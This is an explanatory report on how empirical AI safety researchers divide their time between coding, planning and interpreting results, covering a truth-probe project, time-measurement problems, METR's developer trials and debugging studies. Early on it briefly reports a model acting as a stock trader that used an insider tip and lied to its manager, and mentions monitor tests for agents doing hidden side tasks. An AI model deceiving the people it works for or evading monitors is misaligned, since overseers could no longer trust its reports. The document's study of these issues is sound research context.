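# How empirical AI safety researchers divide their time between engineering, ideation and interpretation

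## What empirical safety researchers do in a project

Empirical AI safety researchers test claims about the safety of AI systems by running experiments on models. Other safety researchers use mathematical proof or conceptual argument. An empirical researcher might ask whether a chatbot gives dishonest answers under pressure, or whether a monitoring program would notice if it did, and then build a test that could support either answer. Most experiments study large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Companies then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

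Empirical safety researchers do several main kinds of work. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model, such as which internal features produce a behaviour. Researchers who do behavioural evaluation study what a model does in a chosen situation. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) recounts an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a model acting as a stock trader used an insider tip and then told its manager that the trade was based on market analysis. Some researchers train a flaw into a model, such as a habit of deceiving users, so that they can study a fault whose origin they know. Others develop methods for supervising models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists among its *Featured Research* a prototype test of whether monitors catch AI agents doing side tasks.

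All of this work involves engineering, ideation and interpretation. Engineering is writing, debugging, launching and maintaining the code and infrastructure for an experiment. Ideation is choosing questions, forming hypotheses and deciding which experiment to run next. Interpretation is reading outputs, plots and transcripts and judging what they show. Researchers who run behavioural evaluations also interpret results, so the term is not limited to interpretability research.

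### A small project from start to finish

A researcher wants to know whether a simple classifier can detect false statements from a model's internal state. She and the bug she encounters are invented, but the datasets, methods and published results come from real work, mainly *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023).

A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words, word fragments or punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, here to sort statements into true and false. Her question has some practical importance because a model can give a wrong answer while its activations encode the right one. *Represented but misread* (2026) documents such a case. On statements containing a negation, probes separated true from false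 perfectly in the base version of the OLMo 2 model (before any training to follow instructions), but the model answered "False" almost every time.

She starts by reading. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that a classifier trained on activations recognised true statements with high accuracy, but Levinstein and Herrmann then found that it failed on statements containing the word "not". These results narrow her question to whether a probe detects truth or another property that correlates with truth in the training examples.

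Marks and Tegmark built their dataset by filling in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", making some statements true and others false. They used simple, uncontroversial facts that the models very probably knew, so that a probe would not fail merely because the model didn't know the facts. Bürger and colleagues, who reused the city statements, count 1,496 of them.

The code has two jobs. It feeds each statement to the model and saves the activations at one layer and one token, and it then trains the probe. For the LLaMA3-8B model Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12, where each statement yields 4,096 numbers. They extracted activations for about 45,000 statements in under two hours on a single graphics processor; at that rate the city statements would take about four minutes. The probe that Marks and Tegmark favoured needs hardly any training. They averaged the activations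 of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and took the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe gives a new statement the score σ(θ·x), where x is the statement's activations minus the overall average and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. It classifies the statement as true if the score is above one half. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20%. They corrected for correlated features when the training and test statements came from the same set.

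Her first run finishes without an error message, but when she plots the activations in two dimensions, they cluster by country. Every statement that ends in "China" sits in the same cluster, whether it is true or false. Marks and Tegmark mention in a footnote that this pattern sometimes appeared when they took the activations over the last word of a statement instead of the full stop after it. She suspects her code reads one token too early. She prints the token at the saved position for a few statements, finds country names, corrects the index and runs everything again.

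The probe now sorts the held-out city statements well, but it does badly on negated statements ("The city of Bhopal is not in India"), so she reads through the errors to find out why. One possible explanation is that the probe has learned how probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-70B, probability and truth have a correlation of 0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" the highest probability.

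That interpretation leads to the next experiments. Marks and Tegmark retrained their probes on statements and their negations together, which improved accuracy on other datasets, mainly on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. As a control, they trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. Those probes scored worse than chance on some datasets where probability and truth are negatively correlated, so probability alone cannot explain what the truth probes detect.

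They then tested whether the model uses the direction θ. If it does, adding θ to the activations of a false statement should make the model label the statement true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-averages probe, trained on city statements and their negations, scored 0.85. A probe fitted by logistic regression, the more common method, scored 0.33. The two had very similar accuracy as classifiers, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

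Then comes the write-up, with its figures, released code and list of limits. Marks and Tegmark conceded that simple statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", and that they had studied a single family of models. They also left the cause of the negation failure unclear. Bürger and colleagues took up that loose end and approximated the activations of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

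where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G marks truth in general, while t_P flips with the grammar. A probe that has met only affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two. On negated statements the t_P part changes sign and works against the t_G part, so the probe fails.

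Follow-up work of this kind has continued for three years. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a control classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish vocabulary, this classifier scored 0.49, about chance, while the published probes on the 13B and 70B models scored 0.97. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes generalise much less well once a task takes a few steps of computation, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) still describes the generality of truth directions as contested.

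### Six areas of work, and a cycle inside the cycle

In *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their jobs and sorted their answers into six areas. He asked about AI research in general, but the areas fit the probe project well enough.

| Step in the probe project | Owen's area | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading earlier papers on truth probes | Studying other work | Preparation for ideation |
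| Choosing the question and the prediction to test | Creating hypotheses | Ideation |
| Building the dataset, writing the code | Designing experiments | Mostly engineering |
| Tracing the wrong-token bug | Designing experiments | Engineering |
| Launching the job and checking that it finishes | Running experiments | Engineering |
| Reading plots and misclassified statements | Analysing results | Interpretation |
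| Deciding to retrain with negations | Creating hypotheses | Ideation |
| Discussing results, writing the paper | Communication | None of the three |

The label "designing experiments" in the middle column is easy to misread. Owen uses it for coding, debugging and performance engineering, which means making existing code faster or able to run at larger scale. The detailed planning of an experiment, which most people would call design, is under "creating hypotheses". Anyone who takes the labels literally would count a week of debugging as a week of thinking about experiments. Dataset work is harder to classify under any scheme, because typing out templates is engineering, but deciding that the statements must be uncontroversial is part of the argument the experiment is meant to support.

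The work of "running experiments" also varies a good deal with scale. Interviewees who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it as a separate task, while one who trained large models kept a spreadsheet of every planned job and when it was scheduled to run. The probe researcher, who used four minutes of computation, was working at the small end of this range. Communication mostly meant informal talk within a project, and several interviewees treated papers and documentation as something of an afterthought.

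Owen's interviewees described moving back and forth within a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. He adds that the loop is recursive, because a bug or an unexpected result in the middle of one experiment starts a smaller round of hypothesis and test. In the case of the wrong-token bug, the researcher saw an odd plot (a result), guessed that the index was off by one (a hypothesis), printed a few tokens (an experiment) and read the printout (another result), all before she had finished what Owen would call designing the original experiment. Her bug raised no error, and one of Owen's interviewees remarked that such bugs are much harder to track down.

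The small rounds are hard to classify because a bug and a finding can look the same at first. The clusters by country came from faulty code. The failure on negated statements could have too, and a careful researcher would check for that before believing it, but it turned out to be the most interesting result of the project. Researchers may only be able to tell afterwards whether an hour spent on such a puzzle was debugging or interpretation. Owen thought it was similarly unclear how to put a time on planning, because it overlaps so much with designing experiments and reading.

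### Finer lists of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks using O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations. The closest entry to an AI researcher, O\*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, lists fifteen tasks. The first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", would cover almost everything the probe researcher did. Others, such as maintaining network hardware and approving budgets, were not part of her project. Neither debugging nor running an experiment appears among the fifteen.

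Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a June newsletter post by Denain, Kwon and Ho, proposes a finer list of AI R&D tasks. Drawing on published literature and brainstorming, they compiled over sixty tasks in six categories, splitting a task wherever its parts seemed likely to become automatable at very different times. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Judging by the names, the new list separates building from designing, which Owen's areas combine, and has no separate category for reading other people's work.

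The taxonomy's level of detail is easiest to see in "Run", which divides into monitoring runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the systems that serve models to customers stable. Each subcategory has its own list of tasks. Denain, Kwon and Ho had companies at the frontier of AI development in mind, and a safety researcher with one graphics processor has no customers to serve and no cluster to maintain. Someone who studies a company's largest models from inside the company might recognise much more of the taxonomy.

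The taxonomy lists tasks but not the hours they take. Its authors rate how far current AI systems automate each task, and they hope to track the fraction of tasks that AI has taken over. That fraction would count a month-long task the same as one that takes a morning, so it could rise quickly while researchers' weeks changed little, or barely rise while their weeks changed a lot.

People use the way researchers divide their hours to predict what automating the engineering would gain. Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps from an instruction) could in principle free most of a researcher's time if coding and debugging take up most of a project, but they would free much less if the time goes to choosing questions and puzzling over results. Some of Owen's interviewees reasoned this way when they guessed that agents able to implement experiments might do the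 work that fills half or more of their hours. One interviewee warned that the overall effect could be much larger or smaller than anyone would predict by counting hours. Owen regarded such estimates as approximate and speculative, and proposed measuring researchers' time directly, for example by screen recording.

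## How the hours are counted, including time spent waiting for compute

Anyone who measures researchers' time has to decide which hours belong to which activity, and which hours belong in the total. These decisions can move the result further than a real difference between two researchers would. An invented week shows by how much. Suppose an empirical safety researcher in the middle of a project works 45 hours:

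| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 12 |
| Debugging | 9 |
| Launching and monitoring runs | 3 |
| Reading outputs | 5 |
| Planning experiments | 3 |
| Reading papers | 4 |
| Meetings | 6 |
| Writing up | 3 |

Engineering takes 12 of the 45 hours (27%) if it includes only writing code, and 24 hours (53%) if it also includes debugging and the runs.

Three of the nine debugging hours might have gone on a strange result that could have been a bug or a finding, like the probe that failed on negated statements. Counting those hours as interpretation would lower engineering modestly, to 47% of the week, but would raise interpretation from 5 hours to 8, or from 11% to 18%. The shares of small categories are much more sensitive to how activities are classified. Planning, for example, takes 7% of the week on its own and 16% if it includes reading papers.

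The choice of total matters just as much. Someone who asks only about time spent on experiments might leave out papers, meetings and writing up. That removes 13 hours, so engineering becomes 24 hours out of 32, or 75%. The same week can therefore produce figures from 27% to 75%, each correct under its own rules. One of Owen's interviewees put debugging at about 70% of coding time, but specified that this counts everything after the first failure as debugging.

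The split also depends on which week someone measures. Another interviewee said research goes in cycles, with a long stretch of working out which problem matters before the "raw execution work" begins, so a time diary from the start of a project might show almost no engineering. A third had spent most of a month implementing variants of a single model component, and a diary from that month would have shown almost only engineering.

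### Labour hours and elapsed time

All 45 hours in the table are labour hours, because the researcher is working during each of them. Suppose her runs also take 60 machine hours that week, while she does other work or is at home. Waiting then takes up 0% of her labour hours, but it may still determine how long the project takes.

How much it matters depends on how the 60 hours are arranged. If they are a single training run that starts at six on Monday evening, any decision that depends on the result has to wait until six on Thursday morning. If they are twenty three-hour runs and she has twenty processors to run them at once, she has all the results by nine on Monday evening. Even if her labour hours are the same in both cases, a project with five such rounds, each building on the result of the last, needs at least 300 hours (twelve and a half days) of elapsed running time in the first case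 and 15 hours in the second.

Similarly, a job that waits a day in a shared cluster's queue adds a day to the round but no machine hours, and no labour hours either as long as the researcher has other work to do. If she has none and watches a progress bar for an hour, that hour counts as labour, and waiting gets a share above zero. Two researchers with the same runs could therefore report quite different shares for waiting just because one of them has a second project. A low share is not evidence that compute is plentiful, which matters for any estimate of how much faster research could go.

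Large runs also have to be organised and monitored. Only two of Owen's eight interviewees described this as distinct work, but it was significant for both. The one with the spreadsheet of planned jobs also had to consult the scheduler's documentation to submit them. The other prepared and launched batches of experiments, then made sure none failed because of a cluster fault or an error partway through. This interviewee added that much of the work of dealing with large clusters would never appear in a typical research paper. A third person, suggesting what future tests of AI systems should cover, gave "babysitting training runs" as an example of very labour-intensive work. None of the three estimated how many hours it took.

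These are hours spent working, so they belong in the "launching and monitoring" row. That row could be far more than three hours for someone who trains large models, but would be close to zero for the probe researcher, whose computation takes four minutes. Owen's interviews are indirect evidence about safety researchers, because he mostly recruited people who improve or build models, along with some from other fields, including interpretability. The interviews do suggest that the size of the experiments affects this row more than whether the research is about safety.

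### Asking people, and logging what they do

The easiest way to find out how people spend their time is to ask them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI tools and asked how they divide their work time among activities. To check the data, METR added up the lower bounds of each person's answers and flagged any total of 150% or more. This limit was generous, since a total of 140% would have passed, but impossible allocations were still by far the most common sign of bad data in the survey.

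Poor memory is one possible cause. Another is fatigue, which many participants complained of and which could make people careless. Some of the overlap may also be real, since someone who reads a paper while a coding agent writes code could reasonably assign the same hour to both activities. Rescaling the answers to add up to 100% gives the right shares only if each person inflated every activity in the same proportion.

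Wording is another source of error. METR asked three questions about how much more value people produce with AI tools, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had intended the answers to two of the questions to be roughly reciprocal, but found a meaningful discrepancy. Questions about how people divide their time may have the same problem, particularly if respondents have to decide for themselves what "debugging" includes.

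*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in self-reports that will probably grow. Once AI tools take over a task, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. They may also overestimate the benefit of a new tool because it is new, or underestimate it once they are used to it.

An interviewer can at least ask what someone means by debugging. Owen's interviews lasted an hour, with 10 to 20 minutes planned for the description of the person's work, and he began by asking people to walk him through a typical day. This works better for learning what the tasks are than how long they take, because a typical day is not an average day when work comes in phases. Most of his interviewees expected automated debugging to speed up their work meaningfully, but they were reluctant to express the speedup in terms of time.

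Software can record what people do as they do it, which avoids relying on their memory. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (Zhao, Gal and Krishnan, 2024) describes a tool for Jupyter notebooks, where users write code in separate cells and run them one at a time. The tool saves the code just before a cell runs, then saves the output or error message. Zhao and colleagues collected 97 such records in four pilot studies of people doing data science tasks, which let them compare how quickly experts and novices worked and how they dealt with errors.

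This method is limited because the tool records something only when the user runs a cell. Half an hour spent studying a plot leaves the same gap in the log as half an hour spent planning the next experiment or eating lunch. An analyst could estimate some of the debugging time from failed runs, which are in the log. But the probe researcher's wrong-token bug produced no error message, so her hunt for it would look like ordinary progress. Activity logs of empirical research therefore cover engineering much better than they cover interpretation or ideation.

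Coding agents produce logs too. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent. The time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR describes this as a soft upper bound on the benefit to each person and puts the true gain substantially lower. The times without AI are a model's guesses, and the sample contains only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, so it is little evidence of how they spent the rest of their week.

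### A trial that compared felt time with recorded time

METR ran the best-known test of how well technical workers judge AI's effect on their time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

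Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then decided at random whether developers could use generative AI on each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI features, and versions of Claude that were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

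The outcome was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative value means AI saved time. The researchers estimated S with a regression that adjusted for each task's forecast difficulty. This mattered because the tasks in the AI condition happened to be slightly harder and the raw difference was 34%. The table below applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

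| Source of the figure | Change in time | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured in the trial | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers had done the work themselves but still misjudged whether AI sped it up or slowed it down. They thought AI had cut a one-hour task to 48 minutes, but in the data it had lengthened the task to 71. In a post about how it communicates its science, METR (2025) said that people's poor estimates of AI speedup were a much more robust takeaway from the trial than the claim that AI slows developers down.

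The measured times in the trial were themselves self-reports, which the developers wrote down after each task. The same people supplied the records that showed a slowdown and the impression that there had been a speedup. They went wrong when they had to compare the work they had done with work they might have done under other conditions, so the trial doesn't show that people have no idea how they spend their time. It is easier for a researcher to say that debugging took nine hours last week than to say that an agent saved her four hours, because the second claim requires her to estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent.

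The developers' forecasts for individual tasks were also informative. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so forecasts accounted for roughly 35% to 40% of the variation in actual times. A correlation can be high even if someone is consistently too optimistic, since it measures whether longer tasks got longer forecasts. Consistent optimism would have little effect on time shares, because misjudging every activity by the same proportion leaves the percentages unchanged. The shares would be wrong if a researcher overstated the time she spent debugging, because it is frustrating, and forgot the ten minutes here and there that she spent looking at outputs. The trial didn't test for errors of that kind.

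Becker and colleagues checked some of the self-reported times against screen recordings. They labelled 128 recordings by hand, totalling 143 hours, and kept 74 for analysis. They dropped recordings of tasks on which the developer had broken the rules about AI, recordings with more than 10% of the time missing or broken, and recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. At most 54 of the 128 therefore had a discrepancy that large, and fewer if some were dropped only for the other reasons. Even reports that people made task by task may therefore have included a fair number of substantial errors.

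The labels had a resolution of about ten seconds and covered activities such as writing code, testing and debugging, searching for information, prompting an AI system, waiting for its output and reviewing what it produced. In tasks with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than in tasks without it, and a somewhat larger share idle. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

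When the screen is motionless, this method doesn't show whether the developer has gone to make coffee or is thinking hard about the problem. That may be tolerable in a study of programming, but it would be a serious gap in a study of research, where someone may do their most important thinking of the week during an hour with a single plot open.

The 19% figure applies to developers who knew their code very well and worked on projects with high standards for accepting changes. Becker and colleagues note that their results are compatible with large speedups in small new projects or unfamiliar code. Much research code is probably closer to that description. The trial also covered only programming, so it didn't measure how AI affects reading results or choosing experiments.

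### What changed in METR's follow-up

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, started the previous August, with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in completion time with AI tools was −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, whereas the original trial's ran from +2% to +39%.

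METR does not trust the new numbers much, mainly because of who took part and what they chose to work on. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

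So the original slowdown no longer describes what coding tools do. METR believes that developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence for how much faster. The lesson about self-assessment has held up better, and in its 2026 survey METR still warned that answers about AI's effect may bear little relation to reality. The median respondent reported working three times as fast on tasks with AI. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work on two or more questions. METR could look at public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

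The second experiment also had a measurement problem that hardly existed in early 2025. Some developers struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while waiting for the agent to finish. If someone spends five minutes writing instructions, leaves an agent to work for 40 minutes and then checks the result for ten, the task takes 55 minutes of elapsed time but only 15 minutes of labour. A developer who records 55 minutes for this task and also counts the 40 minutes towards a second one will overstate the day's total by 40 minutes.

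Waiting for a coding agent is like waiting for a training run in this respect, except that the waits are short and may happen dozens of times a day. The question "how long did this task take?" has therefore become ambiguous. Surveys and diaries now have to specify whether to report the hours of attention or the time until the task was finished, and figures from before and after the spread of agents may not be comparable even where the wording is identical.

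### Surveys of the field

A survey of safety researchers could avoid some of these problems. AE Studio, which does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as their developers intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop) describes three parts of the survey: demographic questions, including each person's role; psychological scales for traits such as conscientiousness and risk-taking; and opinions about the field. None of them deals with working hours.

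The sample included researchers at AI companies, nonprofits and universities, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation, so it would have been useful for comparing hours by seniority. But Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of the respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum. They also did not limit the sample to people who run experiments, so any average would have mixed empirical researchers with theorists.

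METR's 2026 survey did ask about hours, but it was not a survey of the safety field. The 349 respondents included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, as well as software engineers, founders and managers. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, while its own staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond, and METR warns of significant selection bias. METR says it had not had the capacity to analyse some of the data, including the answers on how people allocate their work time. If it can deal with the impossible totals, those answers could give a more recent picture of how technical workers divide their weeks than Owen's interviews do.

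Chan and colleagues want AI companies to collect such data continuously. In March 2026 they proposed fourteen measures of how far AI is automating AI research, one of which is how researchers allocate their time. Software would monitor a researcher's screen, and an AI system would classify the work by activity. Companies would then report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity and track changes. The proposal includes no data, and the software still has to be built. They rate its feasibility as moderate and expect employees to have privacy concerns. They also acknowledge that the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and that hours don't measure how much mental effort an activity takes.

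Their suggested categories would divide the 45-hour week differently again. Writing and debugging code are a single category, which would take 21 hours, or 47%. Running experiments is a separate category at 7%, and planning is part of "designing experiments and formulating hypotheses", also at 7%. The list has no category for writing papers, so the three hours spent on that would need a new category or be left out of the total. Median shares also may not add up to 100%. If three researchers divide their time between coding, interpretation and everything else in the proportions 60/30/10, 30/10/60 and 10/60/30, the median is 30% for each activity, and the medians add up to only 90%.

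Chan and colleagues separate analysing experimental results from reviewing AI-generated outputs and from debugging AI behaviour, because they want to see whether people are moving from doing research to supervising AI systems. These categories are harder to apply to safety researchers, who may read AI outputs all day because the model that wrote them is the subject of the experiment. Reading transcripts in which a model deceives its user is interpretation, while reading the transcripts of a coding agent that wrote the test is supervision. The two could look almost the same on a screen, so the software would have to distinguish the model being studied from the one helping.

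## Time spent writing and debugging code

Until coding agents became common, empirical AI researchers probably spent more of their working hours on code than on anything else. The evidence comes from Owen's eight interviews, a few safety researchers' descriptions of their own days, and studies of debugging in ordinary software. All of the time shares are from 2024 or earlier and are now out of date, because they describe people who wrote most of their code themselves. A researcher who gives the same work to an agent may divide their time very differently.

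### The people Owen interviewed

Owen invited machine-learning researchers and engineers who had published at leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or had similar experience. He found them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals. He mainly sought people who make models more capable by improving how models train or run, enhancing them after their main training, or helping to develop large models.

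Four of the eight had helped develop large language models at leading companies or on leading open-source projects. Three of those four worked mainly on training, and the fourth evaluated models that others had trained. The other four worked on enhancements after training, on architectures and algorithms, and on interpretability. Three of the eight worked at a large industrial lab or had recently left one. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD.

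Owen did not specifically sample safety researchers, and doesn't say which answers came from someone who worked on interpretability. The UK AI Safety Institute funded the study, but wanted evidence about how AI might contribute to AI research. The interviews are still relevant because safety experiments use much the same models and tools. However, they may overstate how much time safety researchers spend on some kinds of engineering, such as making code run efficiently on a large cluster.

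All eight interviewees in Owen's study described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. This is the study's clearest finding about time, but it doesn't show how many hours the work took. Owen used thematic analysis, a common method for studying interviews that is good at showing how many people raised a point. He labelled each person's responses by the themes that recurred in the answers to each question, then went back over the material to include replies to follow-up questions. One interviewee said that most jobs in AI now combine research with engineering, whatever the job title, and that people who don't do engineering are almost always managing people who do.

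The full report describes engineering and debugging as a core part of the work "in most cases", with more senior participants spending less time on them. The web summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), says "in all cases", even for people who had taken on more planning and management. The full report's wording is safer, since two of the eight participants described their jobs as mainly management.

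### Three estimates that cannot be averaged

Owen's interview plan had no question about what share of the week people spend coding. The study's few numbers come from later in the interview, when he showed people two tasks from tests of AI agents and asked how much of their time an AI could save by automating similar tasks. In the first task, the agent must replace a language model's attention mechanism, which lets the model draw on other tokens in the text, with a sparse version that uses only some of them. It then trains the model a little further and measures its performance. The second task is to fix an error in code that runs several operations at once on a graphics processor.

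One interviewee said that an agent that could implement and run well-defined experiments like the first task would automate 60% of their time. This person had spent most of a month on a single component, sparse attention, so the example happened to match their work very closely. The 60% is a share of all their working time, but it is an estimate of what a hypothetical agent would save. It includes launching runs as well as coding, and excludes engineering too open-ended to delegate with a clear instruction.

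The second interviewee put debugging at about 70% of coding time. Owen doesn't report how much of this person's working week went to coding, so the share of the week spent debugging can't be calculated. It would be 35% if coding took half the week and 56% if coding took 80%.

A third interviewee expected an agent for well-defined experiments to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". A three-month project with 45-hour weeks takes about 585 hours, so five hours would be about 1% of the total and five nine-hour days about 8%. This small saving doesn't imply that the interviewee does very little engineering, because they objected that the sample task was too simple to take up much time. They also argued that a person doing something new has to write out the code to see all the decisions it involves, and to keep track of them for when something goes wrong.

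The first and third answers could come from two people who spend the same amount of time on engineering. Suppose both spend 30 of their 45 weekly hours on it. An agent that takes over well-defined experiments would save 60% of the week for someone who spends 27 of those hours on such experiments, but only about 4% for someone who spends two. Averaging the three estimates would therefore mix time saved by a hypothetical agent with time spent debugging, and each estimate would be a share of a different total.

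Five of the eight interviewees thought that an agent for well-defined experiments would speed up AI research significantly, and three thought it would make little difference. But neither of the sample tasks involved building or cleaning a dataset, which one interviewee said takes significant research effort. Like Owen, who proposed screen recording, the interviewee who expected to save only hours or days wanted to track how researchers use their time and to look for the problems that take longest, such as extremely difficult bugs.

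### Safety researchers' descriptions of their days

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had moved from mathematical theory towards experiments, gave unusually specific numbers for how he spent his day, probably in 2022. On days of empirical research, he spent about six hours coding, one hour reading and one to two hours in conversations. Coding therefore took about 67% to 75% of his working time.

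These figures apply only to Turner's empirical days. On theory days he divided his time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking, and he occasionally spent days or weeks writing up results. In a week with three empirical days and two theory days, each eight and a half hours long, he would spend 18 of 42.5 hours coding, or 42%. The list also has no entry for looking at results. He presumably did that while coding, so some of the six hours of coding a day may have been interpretation.

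Ethan Perez described spending about a month of a project choosing what to work on, one to six months on implementation, and about a month on final experiments and the paper. Implementation therefore took between a third and three quarters of the project's duration. He also read results and decided what to run next during that phase, so he must have spent a smaller share of his working hours on code.

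Others reported spending less time on code. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, spent about half of his time in meetings, project discussions and reading groups. The other half included coding and debugging, but also reading and writing papers. On one typical day, Scott Emmons read papers, had a research meeting, handled emails and went to a lab meeting, which left a few hours for code.

Turner's day fits the view of Owen's interviewees that engineering takes a great deal of time, while Kumar's week shows how much many meetings can reduce its share. All of these people described their days from memory, and all had stayed in the field, so people who left because they disliked the work are missing. Ondrej Bajgar, another safety researcher, warned that writing code can feel productive even when it isn't very useful, so six hours of coding in a day doesn't show that the research needed that much.

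### How much of ordinary programming is debugging

Software engineers have studied debugging for decades, but their estimates of how much time it takes vary widely. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (Gu, Jun and Althoff, 2023) says that developers report spending 20% to 60% of their time debugging. *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (Hirsch and Hofer, 2021) gives a range of 30% to 90% of total development time.

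Gu and colleagues attribute their range to *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (Beller, Spruit and colleagues, 2018) and say that *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2021) later confirmed it. But Alaboudi and LaToza mention the range as something developers report, and they cite the same paper by Beller and colleagues for the argument that it is an overestimate.

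Beller and colleagues had good reason for doubt, but their own measurement is narrow. For about two months in 2016, they logged how 458 people used their programming environments, the applications in which developers write and run code. The debugger, a tool in these applications that pauses a program so the user can inspect it, was running for 721.5 of 5,251 active hours, or 13.7%.

Time spent in a debugger can understate time spent debugging, because many developers find bugs with print statements, which are extra lines that display a value while the program runs. Only 132 of the 458 people started the debugger at all, and in a separate survey of 176 developers, 72% said they used print statements. The probe researcher found her wrong-token bug by printing tokens, and in these logs her search would have counted as reading and typing. Debugger time can also overstate debugging. One session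 lasted 90.8 hours, as long as an eighth of the recorded total, presumably because somebody left the debugger open.

Alaboudi and LaToza analysed 15 videos, 30 hours in all, in which 11 professional developers streamed their work on open-source projects, and labelled what the developers were doing. A debugging episode began when an error message appeared, the developer said the output was wrong, or the developer started to reproduce a reported fault, and it ended when the developer solved the problem or gave up. By this definition, the developers spent more than 15 hours debugging and 13 hours programming, so debugging took about 54% of the labelled time.

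The 54% figure lies within the developers' own estimates of 20% to 60%, but those estimates were shares of working time, whereas 54% is a share of coding time. Alaboudi and LaToza chose videos that showed substantial development work, and they cut out breaks and social chat. If someone spends half of their working hours on code, 54% of coding time is 27% of working time.

The range of 30% to 90% is harder to assess. Hirsch and Hofer cite it from a 2017 workshop paper by Ang and colleagues about software that locates faults automatically. Hirsch and Hofer's own survey of 102 programmers can't test the range, because they asked each person about a single bug and not about the rest of their work. The range is also too wide to show much about how programmers spend their time.

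| Debugging share | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20–60% | Working time | Developers' own estimates, quoted by Gu and colleagues |
| 30–90% | Total development time | Earlier paper, cited by Hirsch and Hofer |
| 13.7% | Active time in the programming environment | Logs of debugger use, Beller and colleagues |
| About 54% | Programming and debugging time in selected videos | Observation, Alaboudi and LaToza |
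| About 70% | Coding time | One AI researcher's estimate, Owen |

The last two rows are the easiest to compare because both are shares of time spent on code, and in both, debugging includes nearly everything done after something goes wrong. The AI researcher's figure is higher, but it is one person's guess, so the gap is only weak evidence that machine-learning code takes more debugging than other code.

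Debugging time is also very uneven. In the videos a new episode began after about every eight minutes of programming, and most episodes were over within a few minutes. A few lasted more than 100 minutes, and the longest quarter of episodes accounted for most of the debugging time. Hirsch and Hofer found a similar pattern when they asked programmers about a bug they had just fixed:

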